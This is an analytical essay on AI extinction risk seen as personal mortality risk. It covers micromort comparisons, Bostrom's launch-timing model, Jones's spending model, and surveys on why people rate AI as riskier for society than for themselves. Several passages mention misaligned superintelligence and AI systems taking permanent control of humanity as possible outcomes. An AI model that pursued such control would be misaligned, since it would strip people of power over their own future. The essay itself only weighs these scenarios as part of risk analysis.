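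Legislators had a practical reason to leave such harms out of a safety law. A company can plan to prevent a nerve-agent attack, and a court can count the victims, but no single company controls how much a government depends on its citizens' work and taxes. Adding "loss of democracy" to the definition of catastrophic risk would not change that. A law that addressed such harms would have to regulate whole industries or public finances. It could start by requiring governments to publish the share of their revenue that comes from AI companies.

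## If AI could kill everyone, is that a personal risk?

If an event would kill everyone, each living person's risk of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. For example, a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years gives every person alive a 1% chance of dying that way in that period.

By contrast, Righetti estimates that an AI-assisted epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people on average, or 1 in 6,000 of the world's population. Each person's risk of dying in such an epidemic is therefore about 6,000 times smaller than the chance that it happens.

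### A thousand micromorts a year

A 1% chance of extinction within ten years would expose each person to 10,000 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death), or about 1,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, which is roughly 120 micromorts per person. The extinction risk would therefore be about eight times as dangerous to an average American as traffic.

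Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the yearly death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries at 0.05% to 0.08%, or 500 to 800 micromorts from all causes. An additional 1,000 micromorts a year from AI would more than double their risk of dying. It would add relatively little to the risk for someone aged 90, who already has a large chance of dying within the year.

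Spreading the risk evenly over time is a simplification, because the risk might stay close to zero until AI systems reach some level of ability and then rise sharply.

### A forecast of dying young

In July 2022, a 23-year-old man in Britain estimated his own chance of being killed by AI (AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, 2022, *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*). Many longtermists worry about AI because they give great weight to the people who may live in the far future. He thought the danger to people already alive was reason enough to worry, and he chose his pseudonym to make that point.

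His calculation had three inputs. The first was a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of the chance that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work) arrives in each future year. The second was a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI is built, which he took from an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The third was the British mortality tables, which give the chance of dying at each age.

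He multiplied each year's chance of AGI by 7.9% and added up the results to 2052. The total was 3.7%, which implies about a 47% chance of AGI by then. According to the mortality tables, he had a 5.3% chance of dying from any other cause in the same thirty years. If he died by 2052, the chance that AI was the cause would be 3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3), or 41%.

A commenter called nostalgebraist pointed out that the sum for AI counted some of the author's deaths twice, because it included futures in which he had already died of something else. This makes little difference for a young man. He had only a 5.3% chance of dying of other causes in the whole period, so correcting the error removes at most 5.3% of the 3.7%, leaving at least 3.5%. For a man of 75, who would probably die of something else before 2052, the same mistake would have made the estimate several times too high.

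Nostalgebraist also objected that the 41% should not motivate anyone. Few people die young, and those who do tend to die of things that kill young people. They are more likely to have been hit by a bus than to have had Alzheimer's disease, but that is no reason for a young person to care more about buses. The 41% also depends on the thirty-year window. Over a whole lifetime, the chance of dying of something approaches 100%, while the chance of dying from AI can't exceed 7.9% on these inputs.

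The author replied that an early death takes away more years of life. Someone who avoids being hit by a bus at 23 may gain sixty years, but someone who avoids Alzheimer's at 85 will probably die of something else soon after. This is a fair reason to care about the 3.7%, which is about 1,200 micromorts a year. It doesn't justify using the 41%, which would rise if medicine improved and fall if the author took up motorcycling, even if the danger from AI stayed the same.

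One reader also challenged the claim in the title by estimating the risk from nuclear war. Assuming a 0.39% yearly chance of an exchange between the United States and Russia, and a 50% chance that it would kill a given Briton, the risk over thirty years is 5.7%, higher than the figure for AI. The author accepted the point but said he had been thinking about extinction, where AI may well be the largest risk. A person's own risk of dying also includes wars that fall short of extinction.

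Another reader noticed that Carlsmith's 7.9% covers all existential catastrophes, including ones in which people survive but permanently lose power to AI. If half of the catastrophes left people alive, the author's risk of death would be about 1.8%. Carlsmith later more than doubled his estimate, which would raise the figure. The author's own guess would also raise it: a 25% chance of catastrophe and an even chance of AGI by 2040, which implies a risk of at least 12.5% by 2052.

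### From lightning to 35%

In a later model on the same forum, an American born in 2001 had a 35% chance of dying from AGI, much higher than the earlier figure, and a 43% chance of living to see a cure for ageing. Most of the remaining 22% was the chance of dying before AGI arrives, or of surviving it but dying because nobody ever cures ageing. The model used a median date of 2034 for AGI and its author's pessimistic odds of surviving it. With a median date of 2056 and a risk that began at 15% and fell to 1% by 2060, the chance of dying from AGI dropped to between 1% and 4% for most people.

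At the other extreme, a participant in the forum's debates put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at 1 in a million, about the same as his chance of being killed by lightning. The table converts several estimates to the same unit by spreading each one evenly over the period it covers.

| Estimate | Micromorts per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million over ten years (the comparison with lightning) | 0.1 |
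| 1% over ten years | 1,000 |
| 3.7% over thirty years (the 2022 calculation) | 1,200 |
| 10% over ten years (the claim that Mueller criticised) | 10,000 |

The highest figure is 100,000 times the lowest. Framing the risk as individual or societal cannot explain this gap, because the risk to one person and the risk to humanity are equal in each row. Disagreement about whether extinction by AI is a serious personal danger is therefore disagreement about how likely it is.

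One argument for the very low estimates is based on how long other species survive. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction per decade, and humans are more widespread and resilient than most mammals. A commenter who reasoned this way estimated the risk at 1 in 10 million, and would need to see something like an AI disaster that killed a million people in a year before raising that estimate much.

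The record of other mammals is a sensible starting point, but relying on it alone takes extraordinary confidence, because no other mammal has built machines that might outthink it. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that this record is a good guide, and would put the risk at 1% per decade if it is not. The 0.1% of doubt alone contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000 per decade, ten times the estimate that matched lightning. The 1% could also be wrong, so this doesn't show that the risk is high, but it does show that a tiny estimate needs evidence about AI as well as about mammals.

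### How much is it worth paying to survive?

If extinction is a danger to people now alive, ordinary methods for valuing safety apply to it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) calculated what Americans should pay to reduce this risk if they cared only about their own lives. At the usual American value of $10 million per death prevented, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the pandemic to limit a death risk of about 0.3%.

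How much people should spend depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones's main case assumes a single 1% risk ten years from now. It also assumes that half of that risk can't be removed at any price, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best level of spending is the point where the last dollar is worth as much in extra safety as it would be in consumption. In the model, this is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

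That answer is hard to reconcile with the assumptions. Spending a year's GDP would cost each person $85,000 and remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is worth $25,000 to each person at $10 million per life. Even the first dollar spent, which does the most good, would buy only about 41 cents' worth of safety. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to mix units. Its equations measure spending as a share of ten years' income but value a life in single years of income, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. Jones also ran the model ten million times with varied assumptions and got average spending of 8.1% of GDP, with no spending in a third of the runs, but those results have the same problem.

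With consistent units, the main case justifies no spending if the risk is 1%, and spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the first dollar spent would buy about $2 worth of safety. So the selfish case for large spending can still work, but only if the risk is higher than Jones assumed or can be reduced more cheaply. Many safety measures may well be cheaper, since it is rather pessimistic to assume that spending a whole year of American output would remove only a quarter of the risk.

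A selfish case for collective spending doesn't give any one person a selfish reason to contribute. Someone whose work lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves about 8,200 lives on average, because the world has 8.2 billion people, but their own risk of death falls by only one in a million, which is worth $10 at Jones's valuation. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist conceded this, comparing AI safety to climate change, which may affect a person severely even though they can do almost nothing about it alone.

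### When personal mortality argues for speed

Bostrom uses the personal framing, so far a reason for caution, to argue against long delays. His earlier work helped make extinction a concern for the sake of future generations, but in this paper he takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. All of them will die anyway, about 170,000 a day. He therefore compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

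His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they would die only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds and could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately with a risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate, and would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40.

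The choice is not only between now and never, because safety research may reduce the risk while people wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate today (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p the risk of launching now and r the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk. The wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies it to two starting risks.

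| Yearly fall in the risk | Launching now has a 20% risk | Launching now has a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now |
| 5% | Launch now | Wait 8.8 years, launch at 32% |
| 10% | Wait 8 months, launch at 19% | Wait 9.4 years, launch at 19% |
| 50% | Wait 2.6 years, launch at 3% | Wait 3.9 years, launch at 3% |

The yearly fall is a share of the remaining risk, so a 5% fall takes a 50% risk to 47.5%. A year's wait is justified because this reduction of 2.5 percentage points is larger than the added risk of dying while waiting, which is only about 1.2 points. About 2.5% of people would die during the year, but half of them would have died in a launch anyway. When safety improves by just 1% a year, the risk falls by only half a point, so waiting is not justified. Very fast progress also leads to a short wait, because most of the risk is soon gone.

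Bostrom then considers factors that change the best launch date. A later launch is better for people who care less about the distant future or are averse to gambling with their lives. An earlier launch becomes more attractive if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. In most cases the best delay is still years rather than generations. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he would move quickly towards AGI and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

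Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, push development into secret military projects, or become a permanent ban. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Others have reasoned similarly. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) bases the case for acceleration largely on medicine and prosperity for the billions of people alive today. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 forerunner of Bostrom's model, warns that selfish actors should be willing to take even riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should.

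Economists who leave out life extension get very different answers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs extinction against economic growth of 30% a year and concludes that society should develop such AI only if the one-off risk is below 0.28%. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer. Bostrom's limit is as high as 97% mostly because the benefit he considers is more years of life rather than more consumption. Someone who already has enough to live on would accept little risk of death for a larger income, but might accept a much greater risk for another thousand years.

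### Who gets to choose the operation?

The promise of 1,400 years drew objections. Readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* complained that Bostrom gave no probability that ordinary medical research would slow ageing without superintelligence. He does model a sudden fall in death rates and finds that it would justify a longer wait, but he does not estimate how likely it is. On the forum that produced the 35% estimate, another commenter doubted that even AGI could cure ageing quickly, because researchers would have to wait for people to age.

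A more basic complaint in the same discussion was that the surgeon never asks what the patient wants. People want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and may want to live in a world they understand. An average of life-years ignores most of this. Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is the whole truth about ethics, and that it is worth working out what each part of a complicated morality implies. That is a reasonable defence of writing the paper, though readers may remember the surgery analogy without his qualification.

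The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Full speed ahead!*, objecting that Bostrom does not mention consent at all. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Consent is especially important because people's interests differ. Suppose successful AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. An 80-year-old with 8 years left would gain life expectancy from a launch at any risk up to 71%, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left would gain only if the risk was below 25%. Bostrom recognises this conflict between old and young, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have the least time to wait. But an 80-year-old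 might still oppose an early launch if she cares more about her grandson than about her own chances.

Surveys suggest that most Americans would want more safety before a launch. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that 64% think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A public statement from October 2025 called for a prohibition until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Neither proves a launch would be wrong, since the public can be mistaken about its own interests. But anyone whose argument rests entirely on the interests of living people has some obligation to find out what those people think their interests are.

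### Killing 99% or 100%

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would disagree. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years. If 1% of people survive, they may rebuild, and nearly all of human history may still lie ahead.

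This difference is small when measured as personal risk. Each person's chance of death rises from 99% to 100%, and with today's population the second war kills 82 million more people than the first. If the survivors recovered, and births eventually returned to today's level of about 130 million a year, 130 billion people would be born every thousand years after that. Extinction prevents all of those lives, but no calculation of personal risk includes them.

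A reader of Bostrom's paper used a similar comparison to criticize the simple model. Under that model, accepting a 97% chance of killing everyone for a 3% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years is exactly as good as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live that long. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer it, because it leaves survivors. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not whether the risk is acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance. That is a fair answer, but in giving it Bostrom concedes that life expectancy can't settle the question.

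People disagree about how much to count the generations that would never be born. Someone who holds a person-affecting view can say that extinction harms the people it kills but not those who never come to exist. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* describes the opposite view, that the harm of delay to living people is negligible compared with the loss of all future generations. On that view, living people could have to accept almost any sacrifice. For example, a century's delay that lowered the risk of extinction by a tiny amount could be obligatory even if billions of people died of diseases that AI might have cured.

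Most people probably fall between the two. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant cited falling birth rates and decades of inaction on climate change as signs that people care little about posterity. But another pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Even a small concern for the future can change a decision. Jones also considers a case in which people value one future generation the size of the present one, which triples what is at stake. At a 1% risk, this would raise the value of the first dollar spent on safety from 41 cents to about $1.20, enough to justify some spending.

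### Surviving without control

Micromorts measure only the risk of death, so an outcome in which everyone lives but AI systems take permanent control adds nothing to anyone's personal risk as measured in micromorts. The milder form of gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe is one such outcome.

Bostrom notes that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and takes this as a reason to tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment. This is correct if only survival matters. But a commenter on LessWrong replied that some ways of surviving are worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Another doubted that people would be enslaved, because machines that outperform them at everything would leave no economic reason to do so. A third answered that rulers have often enjoyed dominating others whether or not it was profitable.

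Outcomes like these could reverse Bostrom's result even if they were fairly unlikely, because longer lives make bad outcomes worse as well as good outcomes better. A 10% chance of 1,400 good years is worth 140 years on average, more than the 40 that people have now. But an additional 8% chance of 1,400 years that are as bad as the others are good would lower the average to 28. Whether a comfortable life without political power counts as a good or bad outcome depends on values and can't be settled with mortality data.

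### Distress and life plans

Some readers disliked the 2022 calculation because of how it might affect people. One felt queasy about telling people in detail how they might die, even if it was true, and feared that it would make them less imaginative and worse at choosing careers. Another was more worried about some young people in the movement dying by suicide or through risky behaviour in the next decade than about AI killing them. This commenter suspected a link between poor mental health and dwelling on extinction, but called this an intuition and offered no data. The author said that the same concern had been his main hesitation about posting, and pointed out that 3.7% over thirty years is not very high. Other readers found the personal version useful, including one who had known about the risk for some time without feeling that it applied to him.

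Frightening someone about a danger is most useful when they can avoid it. A Londoner worried about nuclear war in 2022 could leave London. A 1% chance of extinction per decade is about 83 micromorts a month, more than three times Samotsvety's estimate for that Londoner, but nobody can escape it by moving. Voting, campaigning or choosing a career in AI safety may help humanity a little, but will hardly change the risk to the person who does it.

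An essay on the same forum therefore advises people not to rebuild their lives around the danger. It starts with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century, and cuts it to 2% because broad forecasts so often fail. For comparison, it puts an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash at about 1%, of an opioid overdose at 1.5% and of cancer at 14%. People know about these dangers and still have children and save for retirement. Dividing by five was a rule of thumb, so the 2% is no more reliable than the 10%, but the advice would be much the same for either number if the risk is spread over a century.

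The effect on personal plans would depend on the size of the risk. Suppose a 30-year-old would otherwise have an 85% chance of living to 65. An extinction risk of 1% per decade lowers that to 82%, which is no reason to stop paying into a pension. A risk of 10% per decade lowers it to 59%, and spending more of the money while young starts to look sensible. Even then, someone without the pension would badly miss it in the more likely case that humanity survives.

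## Why do people expect AI to hurt society more than themselves?

Surveys consistently find that more people expect AI to harm society than expect it to harm them personally. Wishful thinking may cause some of this gap. But a gap would appear even if everyone judged their own prospects correctly, because a danger can be serious for a country without harming most of its people.

### How large is the gap?

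*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,519 American adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. Participants rated how risky AI would be for society, the average American and "you personally", then how beneficial it would be for each. They answered separate questions about generative AI, which creates text or images. The table gives the share who chose either of the top two answers out of five.

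| Rating | Society | The average American | You personally |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be risky | 48.6% | 34.7% | 24.1% |
| AI will be beneficial | 25.5% | 22.7% | 25.3% |
| Generative AI will be risky | 40.3% | 32.0% | 23.1% |

The top two answers are "mostly risky" and "very risky" in the detailed results, but "very risky" and "extremely risky" in the summary. The figures are therefore more reliable for comparing the three answers than for judging how alarmed people were.

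People expected AI to pose less risk to themselves than to others, but to bring both about the same benefit. So they did not simply think that AI would affect them less than it affects others.

The gap between society and self is 24.5 points, with 13.9 between society and the average American and 10.6 between the average American and the respondent. Overconfidence about one's own future can explain only the 10.6 points, because the questions about society and the average American are not about the respondent. Some people may have thought of harms such as unfair elections, which can damage a country by more than its citizens' combined personal losses. Others may have pictured the average American as a typical person, who would escape a harm that falls on a minority.

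The gap is smaller in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. Pew asked whether AI's impact on society over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, then asked the same about its impact "on you, personally". For society, 40% expected a negative effect and 16% a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one.

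Almost all of the 9-point difference came from the most pessimistic answer: 20% chose "very negative" for society and 12% chose it for themselves, while nearly equal shares chose "somewhat negative". People were also less sure about their own future, but excluding unsure respondents only narrows the gap to about 8 points. Pew may have found a smaller gap than the Wisconsin researchers because it asked people to weigh good effects against bad ones rather than rate the risk alone.

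In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. compared each person's concern about AI's effects on society with their concern about its effects on their own life, which shows how many individuals see a difference in a way that national percentages can't. The study, also from October 2025, covered 403 Americans and was done for the website Clearer Thinking. It found that 43% were more concerned about society, 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives, and 54% were equally concerned about both. The average gap was about half a point on a scale from 0 to 5. Since most people had no gap, those who worried more about society must have rated that concern about 1.3 points higher on average. Clearer Thinking recruited the participants through its online platform, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole country.

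The gap is older than ChatGPT. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 national survey in which 69% of American adults thought AI might harm people in the United States and 51% thought it might harm them personally.

### Optimism, persuasion and the news

Psychologists found similar gaps long before surveys asked about AI. In Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), 258 college students compared their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and bad events less likely. Since a group's chances can't be better than its own average, Weinstein concluded that the students were unrealistically optimistic.

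This theory predicts that people will expect AI to bring less risk and more benefit to themselves than to the average American. The Wisconsin survey fits the prediction about risk well but the one about benefits only weakly, since 25.3% expected large benefits for themselves and 22.7% for the average American.

Another explanation applies to persuasion. In 1983 W. Phillips Davison proposed in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* that people exposed to a persuasive message in the mass media usually expect it to affect others more than themselves. He supported the idea with several small experiments and suggested that it might help explain why people fear heretical propaganda, since they are confident that they would not believe it but worry that their neighbours would.

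The third-person effect fits some of the most common fears about AI. Participants in Clearer Thinking's study of 16 AI dangers worried most about misinformation, then scams and manipulation, then authoritarian governments' use of AI. People who think they can spot a faked video may still worry about how it will affect an election. Similarly, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, trace fears about AI's role in communication to people's different expectations for their own use and for other people's.

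Davison left open whether people exaggerate a message's effect on others or underestimate its effect on themselves. Even someone who correctly believes that no fake video could fool them has reason to worry, because they will live under the government that other voters elect. Davison's theory explains less about jobs, since software can replace a worker without persuading anyone of anything.

News coverage may also widen the gap. In 1984, three studies by the researchers Tyler and Cook supported what they called the impersonal impact hypothesis, which holds that media reports change people's judgements about how common or important a problem is in society, but not about their own risk. This pattern need not involve any error. A report that a bank in another city has replaced 500 staff with AI is evidence about the national economy, but it gives a nurse very little information about her own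 job.

If the hypothesis holds for AI, the gap should grow as coverage increases. Pew found that the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026. The share who expect AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). But that source gives no matching trend for people's own jobs, so these polls can't show whether the gap has grown.

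Some of the gap may have little to do with AI. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American research organisation, surveyed more than 1,500 workers and found that 42% saw AI as a threat to the availability or quality of jobs, but only 24% saw a threat to their own careers. EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* notes that people often rate their own situation more positively than the wider economy.

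Workers in this survey were more likely to see AI as a threat to jobs if they were dissatisfied with their careers, thought good jobs were hard to find, or believed that America no longer valued hard work. Depending on the attitude, these workers were 18 to 26 percentage points more likely to see a threat to jobs in general, but only 9 to 15 points more likely to see one to their own careers. General pessimism therefore seems to affect people's view of the country more than their view of their own future.

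### How everyone can be right

Suppose 10 out of 100 people will lose their careers to AI and the other 90 will be unharmed. Each person is asked whether their own chance of losing their career is at least 10%, and whether the average person's chance is at least 10%. All 100 can correctly say yes about the average person, because the average chance is 10%. The correct answer about themselves depends on what each person knows.

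| What people know | Each person's own chance | People who correctly say their own chance is at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who will lose | 10% for everyone | 100 |
| Which 20 people have the most exposed jobs | 30% for those 20, 5% for the other 80 | 20 |
| Exactly who will lose | 100% for 10 people, 0% for the other 90 | 10 |

In every row, the average of the 100 personal chances is 10%, the same as the average person's chance. But a survey that counts how many people feel at risk would show a gap of 80 or 90 points in the lower two rows, even though nobody has made a mistake. The gap disappears if nobody knows anything about their own position, or if the harm is spread evenly. For example, if AI cost all 100 people a tenth of their income, everyone should give the same answer about themselves and the average person.

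The same arithmetic weakens the original evidence for unrealistic optimism. *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: a cautionary note* (Harris and Hahn, 2011) showed that unbiased people can look optimistic for purely statistical reasons. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain develop. In its example, people know their own future and rate their chance of getting the disease on the usual scale, from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The 6% who will get it answer +3. The other 94% might cautiously answer −1, although their true risk is zero. The average answer is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1, or −0.76, which a psychologist would normally interpret as optimism. To bring the average to zero, the 6% would have to answer about +16, but the scale stops at +3.

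Harris and colleagues then ran five studies designed to remove such distortions and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people even overestimated the chance of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones. Some people may still be too hopeful about AI, but rating their own risk below the average person's is not enough to show it.

Under the statistical explanation, if AI made a few people rich and did little for anyone else, people who judged their chances accurately would expect less benefit for themselves than for society. In the Wisconsin survey, the figures for personal and societal benefit were nearly equal. This could mean that people expect the benefits to be widespread, as with a chatbot that anybody can use, or that they expect the benefits to be concentrated but are too hopeful about getting a share, and the survey can't distinguish between the two.

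A large gap between the risk people see for society and the risk they see for themselves is much harder to justify for extinction, which would kill everyone. However, none of these surveys compares people's estimates of extinction risk for humanity with their estimates of their own risk of dying in such an event.

People seem to know something about their own exposure to AI, at least where jobs are concerned. Retired people have no job to lose, yet many polls include them in the personal figure. In the *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 29% of adults said in February and March 2026 that they were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Another 30% were not working, and leaving them out raises the worried share to about 41%. Only 8% of people aged 65 and over were worried, compared with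 44% of those aged 30 to 49. In the summer, 58% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over the next ten years. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but excluding people who were not working narrows the apparent gap from 29 percentage points to about 17.

### Do people who use AI worry more about themselves?

If inexperience causes the gap, it should be narrower among people who use AI. *Substance or Spectacle?* (Ford, 2026), a paper from the Phoenix Center, a Washington policy institute, concludes that the gap is narrower among them. Ford analysed the answers of about 5,100 employed Americans to a December 2022 Pew survey. Of these, 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, and 40% expected a major impact on themselves.

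Ford found that, among less frequent users of AI, 49% of people who expected a major impact on workers generally also expected one on themselves, compared with 9% of those who expected no major impact on workers generally. Among frequent users, the figures were 59% and 9%. The gap was therefore about 40 points for less frequent users and 50 points for frequent users. Ford argues that using AI makes its effects on one's own work easier to imagine. The gap should have been smaller among frequent users if people instead used their knowledge of AI's flaws to reassure themselves, and the same in both groups if people had a fixed habit of feeling safer than others.

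EIG seems to have found the opposite, since workers in its survey who used AI were much less worried. Those who did not use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than users to see it as a threat to jobs and 18 points more likely to see it as a threat to their own careers.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as worry. Ford calls the expectation of a major impact "concern", but Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 119 Internet & Science Topline* (2023) shows that the question was about the size of the impact, not whether it would be good or bad. Pew asked separately whether AI at work would help or hurt. Among all adults, 28% expected a major impact on themselves, but only 15% expected AI to hurt them more than it helped. EIG asked people to choose between a threat, an opportunity and no real effect. An accountant who enjoys using AI every day could expect a major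 impact in Pew's survey and choose "opportunity" in EIG's.

The two studies also measured use differently. Ford used a question from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 119* (2023) that began "Just your impression" and asked how often people interacted with AI. Ford counted anyone who answered "several times a day" or "almost constantly" as a heavy user. ChatGPT had been out for only about two weeks at the time, and the survey's examples of AI included spam filters, playlist recommendations and fitness trackers. Only 51% of people correctly identified spam filtering as a use of AI. Some of Ford's heavy users may therefore have noticed AI in everyday products rather than used it for work. EIG asked directly whether people used tools such as ChatGPT in their jobs or personal lives.

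With EIG's figures, the answer also depends on how one measures the gap. If the 31 and 18 points are simple differences between the groups, about 31% of users saw a threat to jobs and 18% saw one to their own careers, compared with 62% and 36% of everyone else. Measured in percentage points, the gap is half as large among users (13 instead of 26). But in both groups, the share worried about their own careers is a little under 60% of the share worried about jobs in general. Users were less worried about both, and there is no sign that they were more likely to extend their general worry to their own careers.

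In an Annenberg survey from early 2026, 34% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 46% of people who had not used it in the past month. But among workers, heavy users and non-users were about equally likely to worry about their own jobs or hours (roughly 42% and 46%). The sample included fewer than 200 non-users, so that difference is too small to mean much.

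None of these studies can show that using AI changed anyone's mind, because people who dislike AI may avoid it and people whose jobs are most exposed to it may have to use it. Ford acknowledges that frequent users may face more real risk, and that people who already connect AI with their own work may use it more for that reason. Age also complicates the link between use and attitudes. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI but are more likely than older adults to expect it to harm both society and themselves.

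Ford suggests that the gap will shrink as more workers gain experience. By February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, and Pew still found a gap of 9 points. That is only weak evidence against the prediction, because Pew's questions had changed since 2022 and no longer focused on work.

A better test would ask workers for the percentage chance that they will lose their job to AI within five years, then interview the same workers when the five years are over. If the average answer was 10% but 20% of them had lost their jobs to AI, the group was too optimistic, even though most of those who felt safe were right. Annenberg has shown that repeated interviews are practical over a shorter period, since about 93% of the people in its spring survey took part again that summer.

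## Which framing moves people to worry about AI or support rules?

Warnings about what AI will do to workers in general can raise support for government action without making people more afraid for their own jobs. When people have to choose between messages, they prefer warnings about jobs and children to warnings about extinction. A message can attract attention, make people worry about themselves, win support for a policy or give people more accurate beliefs, but it often does one of these without the others, so these results don't identify a single best message.

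### One person's story and the general picture

Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, calls news about particular cases episodic and news about general conditions thematic. Springer and Harwood (2015) summarise Iyengar's earlier experiments on news about crime, poverty and unemployment. People who saw thematic coverage held society responsible, pointing for example to failed government programmes or the state of the economy, while those who saw coverage of particular poor people were more likely to blame the poor. Television relies heavily on single cases, and Iyengar argues that this hides the connection between national problems and what political leaders do.

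An episodic news story about one person can have an effect on policy arguments similar to that of a figure for individual risk, since both make a problem look like a private matter. But the story describes somebody else's misfortune and gives viewers no idea of their own chances.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in American focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected AI's risk to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

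Single cases can also make people think about government. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero for years, despite prominent warnings about extinction, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Viewers of Iyengar's poverty stories could blame the person who was suffering, but when a child dies after using a commercial product, people can blame a company and ask for an obvious kind of rule. However, the search figures measure attention, and they show only that it rose at the same time as the coverage.

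### Fear for oneself and fear for the country

In *The consequences of terrorism*, Huddy, Feldman and colleagues examined whether people who felt personally threatened after the attacks of 11 September 2001 also saw the national consequences differently. Perceptions of personal and national threat were related but clearly distinct. People who felt personally threatened did somewhat more to reduce their own risk, but did not expect terrorism to do more damage to the economy. This fits older research in which personal circumstances had a limited effect on political judgements. The researchers did not ask about any policies, so the study is not direct evidence about support for them.

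A later telephone survey, reported in *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies* (Huddy, Feldman and colleagues, 2005), distinguished believing that terrorism was a threat from feeling anxious about it. People who perceived a greater threat were more eager to retaliate. Anxiety made people more averse to risk, which could reduce their support for dangerous military action.

A poll of how many people are "concerned" can therefore combine groups who want opposite things. The same could happen with AI. Someone who thinks of it mainly as a rival country's weapon may want their own country to build it faster, while someone anxious about the technology itself may want everyone to slow down.

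### Helping other people through the disruption

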